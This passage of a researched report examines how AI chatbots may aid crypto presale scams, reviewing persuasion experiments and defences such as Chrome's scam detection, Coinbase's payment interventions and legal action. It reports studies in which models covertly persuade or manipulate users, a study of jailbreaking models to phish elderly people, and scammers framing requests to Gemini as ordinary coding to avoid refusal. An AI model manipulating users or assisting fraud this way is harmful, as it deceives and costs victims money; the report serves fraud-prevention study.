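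The political experiments suggest why the AI did better. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

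The Google Coin chatbot seems to have had few claims to draw on, since it kept returning to the same selling points. If chatbots persuade people by having many claims to make, this one may have been much less persuasive than Claude was in the experiments. A scammer could easily invent more claims for it, but each would give a suspicious visitor something to check.

### More trust without more money

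People can trust a chatbot more even when they don't give it what it asks for, or when it asks for nothing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 572 people, about a quarter of whom acted as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study involved no deception, and ChatGPT had no instructions to raise donations.

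Participants rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread around their average). Yet they planned to give an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. Differences this small could be due to chance.

ChatGPT affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. People may trust an adviser that agrees with them because it doesn't challenge their plans. Claude, by contrast, pursued a goal in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results, although the money was also less real to participants because it was a lottery prize that most of them would never win. A scammer's chatbot also has a goal, so high trust ratings for ordinary AI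 assistants are weak evidence of how much money it could raise.

### Open and hidden persuasion

In most experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot, which guarantees a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that guarantee. They built their own AI assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month before the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

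Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the normal assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the two effects equaled shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

The hidden version had few chances to persuade people because the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the treated group, and four in ten people never saw a mention. Even among those who received its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark probably persuades people much less than a sustained argument does.

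A visitor who opened the chat on the Google Coin site was already talking about the coin, so the single open conversation is the better comparison. People in that conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and many changed their minds anyway. The Google Coin chatbot could therefore still have been effective even though it was obviously meant to sell the coin. But changing their opinions about government policy did not require participants to spend money. They also knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive material.

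### Choosing a product and paying for it

Shopping is closer to the Google Coin case than politics is. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Readers used either a search page or a chatbot, and afterwards tried to name any books the site had promoted. The last column gives their average accuracy, with anyone who noticed no promotion scored as zero.

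| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

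Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, which a clear warning did not significantly reduce.

The researchers then offered each reader $1 in place of the chosen book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The chatbot had changed which book people chose, but it had not made them noticeably more likely to prefer a book to cash. The choice between book and cash matters more for a presale site, because it sells one product and its visitors have to want that product more than their money.

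Salvi and colleagues interpret the result more favourably for the chatbot, because persuaded readers kept their chosen book instead of taking a dollar as often as everyone else. The researchers instructed the chatbot only to promote certain books, so one also instructed to talk readers out of taking the dollar might have convinced more of them to keep their book. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of readers keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuading chatbot. No reader lost anything, since each ended up with a free book or a dollar.

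### Gemini on a mock investment platform

Google DeepMind has tested a real Gemini model's ability to promote investments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on public policy, health and finance with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the finance experiments, participants believed they were trying out an AI-driven investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. Some then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one of the funds, while others read cards that also favoured one fund. Afterwards, everyone could divide the sum again.

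Participants then received a small bonus, $1 in the US, which they could keep or stake on their chosen strategy. The stake could supposedly double, stay the same or fall by half. People who had chatted with Gemini were significantly more likely to invest the bonus than people who had read the cards. In some of the chats, Gemini had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency, but this made no detectable difference to how many people invested.

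This comparison is close to the Google Coin case, where the same sales pitch could appear on a page with or without a chatbot. Of these experiments, it provides the best evidence that a chatbot can add to the effect of an investment page. The effect may not depend on trickery. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have helped people engage more deeply with the technical details than the cards did. A fake investment could also benefit from this if a clear explanation makes buyers feel they understand it.

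The health experiments are a reason not to generalise. Participants could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement, and chatting with Gemini had no detectable effect on whether they did. The cards in those experiments imitated customer reviews, which may have been more persuasive than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. A chatbot may therefore add little to a sales page that is already persuasive.

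Participants risked only a tiny sum, which they had just been given. In the US, they could lose at most 50 cents. The funds were invented and no investment took place. The researchers explained this at the end and used a quiz to check that participants had understood.

### Trust in AI advice and the effect of a name

People can be poor judges of an AI adviser's quality. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) compared advisers with different personalities. Participants trusted an extroverted adviser more than a conscientious one, even though the extroverted one gave worse advice. They also could not tell whether an adviser had tailored its advice to them, although tailored advice led to better decisions. A friendly manner could therefore help a fraudulent adviser win trust.

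Borrowing Gemini's name might also help, but none of these experiments compared a chatbot under a famous name with the same chatbot under an unknown one. The closest evidence concerns familiarity. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant's hidden arguments shifted the views of people who already trusted it by 0.060 standard deviations and the views of people who did not by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A chatbot inside the final survey had a much larger effect, so persuasion evidently did not require a month of familiarity.

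In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and chose how much to invest through an adviser. Depending on the group, the adviser was described as an ordinary AI, an AI with a certificate, an AI proven to work correctly, or a named human. A researcher could test the effect of a brand name directly by replacing these descriptions with "Gemini" and an invented name.

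The Google Coin site displayed Google's logo as well as the chatbot, so visitors may have trusted the coin before they typed anything. To separate the logo's effect from the chatbot's, a researcher would also need to compare four versions of the page, one with both, one with only the logo, one with only the chatbot, and one with neither.

### How far the results carry over to the Google Coin site

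*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. It points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use persuasive AI, but there is no evidence so far that it is working for them. The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence about fraud, because victims and police often cannot tell whether a chatbot played a part. But it is a good reason to look at each step of a visit to the Google Coin site separately.

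Visitors had to reach the Google Coin site before the chatbot could sell them anything. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers clicked a link. AI-written messages can bring some older people to a scammer's page, but the study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show that AI-written ones bring more. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anyone who clicked went to a page that explained the experiment, and the researchers didn't ask for money. It is also not known whether any of Google Coin's visitors came through email.

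Unlike paid participants, people who reached the site had come to a page about a cryptocurrency, presumably with some interest in buying one, and those who opened the chat did so by choice. This could have helped the scammers. Some visitors may have been ready to buy already, so sales alone would not show what the chatbot added. Experiments avoid this problem through random assignment, but a live site has no equivalent.

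The fake Gemini chatbot then had to sell a stranger's product with false claims. Save the Children is a real and well-known charity, so Claude did not have to convince anyone that it existed. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on false claims. In that study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Chatbots that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the chatbot as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against. False claims are therefore no great handicap in conversation, but a buyer has more reason to check them, because believing a conspiracy theory puts no money at risk.

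The experiments cover the short chat better than any other step. Both the donation experiment and the mock investment platform show that a few exchanges can change what people do with small sums. The week-long WhatsApp experiment is less relevant because its agent pretended to be human and had time to build a friendship. The Google Coin chatbot didn't have that time, and it openly presented itself as an AI.

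There is less evidence about what happened when visitors had doubts. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, the agent sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, and volunteers readily accepted excuses such as "I am so forgetful today". But they already liked the agent and were not about to pay it anything, whereas the Google Coin chatbot had to handle questions about its company and regulator from strangers. None of these experiments tested how buyers react when a chatbot will not say who is selling. In the interviews, insiders insisted that experienced staff should handle the final request for money, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. This may explain why a scammer would bring in a "manager" at this point. A presale site loses much less when a conversation fails, since it has spent only a few minutes on the visitor.

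None of these experiments tested whether people would spend their own money. The participants who could give up money were deciding about a bonus, a prize or a free book provided by the researchers. A hundred Google Coins cost $395, payable in Bitcoin to an unknown recipient. People are probably more careful with that sum than with a £1 bonus. But no researcher offered participants seven times their money back, and the hope of a large profit can make people less careful.

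Researchers could randomly assign people to see a presale page with or without a chatbot, then count how many in each group click "Buy". The button would lead to an explanation of the study, as the links in Heiding and Lermen's emails did, so nobody would lose money. This would measure whether the chatbot made people more willing to start a payment, though in a real presale some of them would change their minds before sending the Bitcoin.

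## What has been tried against such sites

The visitor, the browser and perhaps an exchange could each have stopped a payment before it reached the operators of the Google Coin site. Courts and regulators can also pursue the operators if they can be found. Few of these measures have published results, and most of those results come from the companies that run the measures.

### What a visitor can check

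Malwarebytes ended its report with advice on spotting a scam chatbot. Judging by the replies Dasic recorded, most of this advice would have exposed the Google Coin site, but a better chatbot could get around much of it.

| Advice | On the Google Coin site | With a better chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which legal entity and regulator stand behind the offer | Exposed it, because the chatbot would not answer | It could give false details, or a real company's |
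| Distrust a specific future price | Exposed it | It could hint at large gains without a number |
| Distrust urgency | A weak sign, since genuine presales have deadlines too | It could leave the deadline out |
| Distrust a famous AI assistant on another company's site | Exposed it, if the visitor noticed that the site was not Google's | It could use an invented name |
| Search for the project's name with "scam" or "review" | Easy after 18 February, less certain before | No difference, but the scammers could choose a new name |
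| Check the website of the company named | Exposed it, because Google has no cryptocurrency | No difference |

The question about the legal entity offers less protection than it seems to. Google's registration details are public, so a chatbot posing as its assistant could give them correctly. Malwarebytes tells readers to verify any answer they get, but a company register can only confirm that a company exists, not that it runs a particular website. To check that, a visitor has to look for the offer on the company's own site.

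The visitor also has to get to that site independently, because a chatbot can supply a link to a fake announcement. Arntz gives this advice about fake giveaways, and adds that viewers don't need to work out whether a video is AI-generated, since the request for payment is warning enough. The same applies to chatbots, because a genuine Gemini model under a scammer's instructions would be no safer than a scripted bot with Gemini's name on it.

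Malwarebytes warns that no legitimate investment product promises a specific future price. This rule is too broad, since an ordinary bond promises a fixed repayment on a fixed date. But it is useful for judging a token that will trade on an open market, because no seller can know what buyers there will pay.

Malwarebytes offers no evidence that people who read such advice lose less money. The advice may not work, since a clear warning in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues did not significantly reduce how often readers chose a promoted book. A warning that a site is fraudulent is much more serious than a label on an advertisement, so it might work better. But the advice only helps people who stop to check, and a visitor excited about a sevenfold profit may not do so.

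### Scam detection in Chrome

Browsers can warn people who don't think to check. Google Chrome does this through Safe Browsing, which traditionally compared each address with a list of known dangerous sites. The list can't include sites that nobody has found yet, and Google estimates, according to the technology news site TechRound, that the average malicious site stays online for less than ten minutes. A presale site probably has to last longer, because buyers expect to return to their dashboard, but its operators can easily move it to a new domain.

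Chrome also has an optional mode called Enhanced Protection, which examines the page itself. In 2025 Google added a small Gemini model that ran on the user's device and looked for fake technical support pages. On 20 October 2026 Google announced that it had switched to a more powerful Gemini model on its servers, which would also look for other scams, such as fake antivirus pages and fake browser updates.

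According to Google's announcement, which a Windows forum reposted as *Google Chrome latest defenses against evolving web scams*, Chrome first looks for strong signs of a scam and sends the page's text to Google only if it finds them. Gemini then identifies the brand the page represents and the page's purpose, and scores how likely the page is to be a scam. Safe Browsing combines this analysis with other evidence, including the domain's reputation, to reach a verdict.

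A high-confidence verdict triggers Chrome's familiar full-page red warning. For less certain cases, Google has added a milder "suspicious site" warning in the address bar, according to Li (2026) in *Google says Chrome's Safe Browsing Enhanced Protection mode makes users 10x safer*.

This method looks well suited to detecting brand impersonation, because a page that claims to be Google's and asks for cryptocurrency on a domain unrelated to Google contains an obvious contradiction. The fake Apple iToken site could show X's preview program a different page from the one people saw. That trick should not work here because Chrome takes the text from the visitor's own browser.

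A chatbot could make detection harder, though. Its replies appear only after the visitor types something, so a check made when the page loads would miss them. Scammers could keep the page fairly bland and have the chatbot give the price forecast. Google's description of the process does not mention chat windows. The Google Coin scammers put the presale stage and the listing date on the page. They had no need to hide these details, since their site appeared eight months before the announcement.

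Google has published three figures for how much safer Enhanced Protection is than the standard mode. Google (2022) found that Enhanced Protection users fell for phishing 20% to 35% less often. In February 2025, Google's *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* described them as "two times as safe" from phishing and other scams. Google raised this to ten times in its October 2026 announcement. If "ten times safer" means a tenth as many successful scams, the reduction is 90%, compared with 50% in 2025 and at most 35% in 2022.

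These figures describe the whole Enhanced Protection mode, which has many other features, so they don't show how accurate Gemini is. They also may not be comparable, because the 2022 figure is for phishing alone, while the latest one also covers scams such as the abuse of browser notifications. People choose whether to turn the mode on. Those who do may be more careful than other users, which would make it look better than it is, or they may turn it on because they take more risks, which would make it look worse.

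To judge the detector, outsiders would need to know how many scam pages it misses and how many honest pages it flags. Because scam pages are rare, even a detector that seldom flags honest pages can give mostly false warnings. Suppose a detector checks a million pages, of which 100 are scams. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one honest page in a thousand, roughly 1,000 of its 1,090 or so warnings will be false. Chrome reduces this problem by sending Gemini only pages that already look suspicious, but the new, milder warnings make it worse, since Google introduced them to warn about more pages on weaker evidence.

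Rijo (2026) points out in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* that Google has not published the threshold between the two kinds of warning, the patterns that trigger the milder one, or any process for correcting a mistake. He worries about warnings on honest pages that use countdown timers and other sales pressure. A genuine token presale on a new domain could easily be such a page.

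The protection also reduces privacy, because Google receives text from some of the pages people visit. Google promises not to log or keep this text, or train models on it. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, still calls the new version "more intrusive". People who stay with the standard mode avoid this and may still benefit a little. When Google introduced the on-device version, it said that dangerous sites found through Enhanced Protection would go onto the lists that protect everyone.

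### Stopping the payment at an exchange

If the visitor pays from an account at an exchange, the exchange can still intervene. The best-documented example involves a fake giveaway. According to Colliander (2026), in *Falsk Musk lovade dubbla pengarna*, Tesla presented its "flying" Roadster at a SpaceX test site in Texas on 15 October 2026. At the same time, scammers ran a YouTube stream in which a deepfake of Elon Musk promised to double any cryptocurrency that viewers sent.

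More than 500,000 people watched the stream, and hundreds of Coinbase customers tried to pay within about two hours. Coinbase's *Consumer Protection Tuesday*, published on 17 November, reports that the company's AI defences stopped $4.7 million, about 91% of the money, "with no humans in the loop".

Coinbase's system has three parts, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-захист Coinbase заблокував переказ $4,7 млн шахраям із дипфейком Ілона Маска* (2026). Machine-learning models check each transfer as the customer makes it, looking for links to fake giveaways, imitation of brands and newly created wallets. If a transfer looks risky, an AI agent briefly chats with the customer, explaining how the scam works and asking questions meant to raise doubts about the scammer's story. The system also estimates how reliable each of the agent's messages is before it is sent, and can add further barriers to the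 payment. Coinbase had not trained the system on a giveaway tied to a product launch, but it recognised familiar elements such as urgency and a promise to multiply the money.

The conversation is needed because these customers had logged in and approved the payments themselves, so the usual checks for a stolen password would have found nothing wrong.

An exchange can block a payment only before it sends the money. Customers of an exchange do not normally hold the secret keys to their cryptocurrency, so when they press "send", they are asking the exchange to sign a transaction for them, and it can refuse. After the transfer, the exchange has no more power over the money than anyone else. If the receiving address belongs to another exchange, that exchange may be able to freeze the account if asked, but scammers often move the money on within hours.

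Coinbase has not disclosed how much got through, but its figures imply between $400,000 and $500,000. If the $4.7 million was 91% of the total, customers tried to send about $5.2 million. That excludes payments from other exchanges or from viewers' own wallets. If "hundreds" of customers means between 200 and 900, the average customer tried to send between about $6,000 and $26,000, far more than the $395 in the Google Coin chatbot's example.

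The 91% is a share of attempted payments, and it may overstate how much money the system saved. Some customers might have changed their minds anyway, and others might have paid later from another account. If Coinbase counted repeated attempts by the same person separately, the total would also be too high. The company's summary doesn't include how many legitimate payments the system interrupted that day. Still, a delay of a few minutes can help a lot when the offer ends with the livestream.

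A presale like Google Coin's would be harder to catch. In the giveaway, hundreds of one exchange's customers tried to pay the same scammers within two hours, which stands out. A presale may receive only a few payments a day over several weeks, and buying a new token is normal for an exchange's customers. Exchanges could block the six addresses that Malwarebytes published, but the operators can create new ones at no cost. The operators could also have their chatbot prepare buyers for the exchange's questions, for instance by advising them to describe the payment as a transfer to their own wallet. A visitor who already holds Bitcoin in a private wallet can pay without using an exchange.

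### Google's lawsuit against Outsider Enterprise

Blocking pages and payments leaves the operators free to try again. On 12 June 2026, Google sued a group it calls Outsider Enterprise in a federal court in New York. Swift (2026), in *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products*, describes the suit as the company's first over misuse of Gemini.

Google alleges that the group, which it believes is based in China, sold a service for building phishing sites for as little as $88 a week. The Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026) reports that the service was meant for criminals with little or no technical skill. Customers could use one of its templates or have an AI model write a new page. According to PYMNTS's *AI Scam Surge Prompts Google to File Lawsuit*, the complaint describes members presenting their requests to Gemini and other models as ordinary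 programming tasks. In one example, someone asked for code for a gift redemption page, then used the group's software to turn it into a live scam site. Legitimate shops also need such pages, so the request alone gives a model little reason to refuse.

Customers used text messages to draw victims to the sites, which collected card numbers and personal information. Law360's *Google Sues Phishing Ring Over Using AI To Build Scam Sites* puts the alleged number of victims at more than 100,000.

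Accounts of the scale differ, partly because some writers confuse websites with web addresses. Google counted more than 9,000 fake websites. It also detected more than 1.59 million web addresses linked to the group between November 2025 and April 2026, according to the complaint, as quoted in Baird Holm's *Google Joins the Fight Against Fraud*. One site can have many addresses, but Swift's summary reports the larger figure as 1.5 million fake websites. Yona's *Google Turns To RICO in Battle Against 'Outsider Enterprise' Cybercriminals* gives the number of text messages sent over two weeks in May as 2.5 million. Ubergizmo's *Google Gemini AI Exploited In Massive International Cybercrime Scam* (2026) gives it as 5 million, possibly because the "2." was dropped from the start of the number.

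Google relies on two laws. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law aimed at organised crime, lets a business harmed by an organised group's pattern of crimes sue for three times its losses. Google alleges repeated wire fraud, or fraud committed through electronic communications. It also claims trademark infringement, unfair competition and false advertising under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark law.

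The 25 defendants are unnamed, and Yona notes that the complaint mostly identifies them by their Telegram handles, so Google is unlikely to collect much in damages. Google also asked the court to order the group to stop, and a judge has since barred the group's members from using Gemini and other AI tools for text message scams, apparently on 26 June 2026. Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* quotes the judge's finding that the group had "threatened the security of the internet".

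Unidentified defendants who probably live outside the United States can ignore such an order, but the companies they depend on are more likely to comply. A domain registrar or hosting company may hesitate to act on a complaint from Google but remove a site after receiving a court order. It is not yet known whether this has reduced the number of scam sites. The FBI planned its own action against the group alongside the lawsuit.

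### Misuse of Gemini and imitation of it

Outsider Enterprise allegedly misused the real Gemini, whereas the Google Coin scammers imitated it, and Google has different ways of responding to each.

To counter misuse of Gemini, Google can close accounts, search its records and change how the model responds. Yona reports that Google has added safeguards since discovering the group's activity, though Ubergizmo notes that the company has not disclosed them. Neither these measures nor an order barring scammers from using Gemini would affect a site that merely copied Gemini's name and icon onto a different program.

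Trademark law covers imitation better, because it protects names and logos regardless of the software behind them. Google's trademark claims against Outsider Enterprise would make sense even if the group had never used AI, since its templates copied Google's sites. The same claims would probably apply to the Google Coin site, which used a "G" logo and called its assistant "Gemini". Google would still have to find the operators, or at least the companies that hosted their site.

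### The US rule against impersonating businesses

The FTC can act against imitation without waiting for the trademark owner. Its rule on impersonating governments and businesses took effect on 1 April 2024. It prohibits falsely posing as a business or misrepresenting an affiliation with or endorsement by one. The deception must be material, meaning likely to affect people's decisions, and it can be direct or implied.

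A fake Gemini on a presale site almost certainly falls under this rule. The chatbot called itself the official helper of a "Google Coin platform" beneath Google's logo, which at least implies a connection with Google, though a defendant might argue that a chatbot named after a product does not pose as a business. The "Trusted By Industry" banner probably broke the rule separately by suggesting that companies such as Coinbase had endorsed the coin. It makes no difference whether a language model, a scripted bot or a person wrote the messages.

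Deceiving customers was already illegal, so the rule mainly expands the remedies. In 2021 the US Supreme Court took away the legal route the FTC had most often used to recover money for victims. But when someone breaks a specific rule, the FTC can ask a court for refunds and civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

The FTC counted five cases under the rule in its first year, including cases against student debt relief companies that had allegedly claimed ties to the US Department of Education. Such companies have offices, staff and bank accounts, so a court can freeze their assets. The operators of an anonymous presale site don't have any of these in public view. In the same year the agency had 13 websites taken down for posing as the FTC, which is closer to the action needed against a fake Google site.

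In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to people who supply impersonators with goods or services and know, or have reason to know, how their customers will use them. The extension could cover sellers of ready-made scam sites, like the $500 kit for nonexistent Tesla tokens. These sellers may be easier to find than their customers because they have to advertise.
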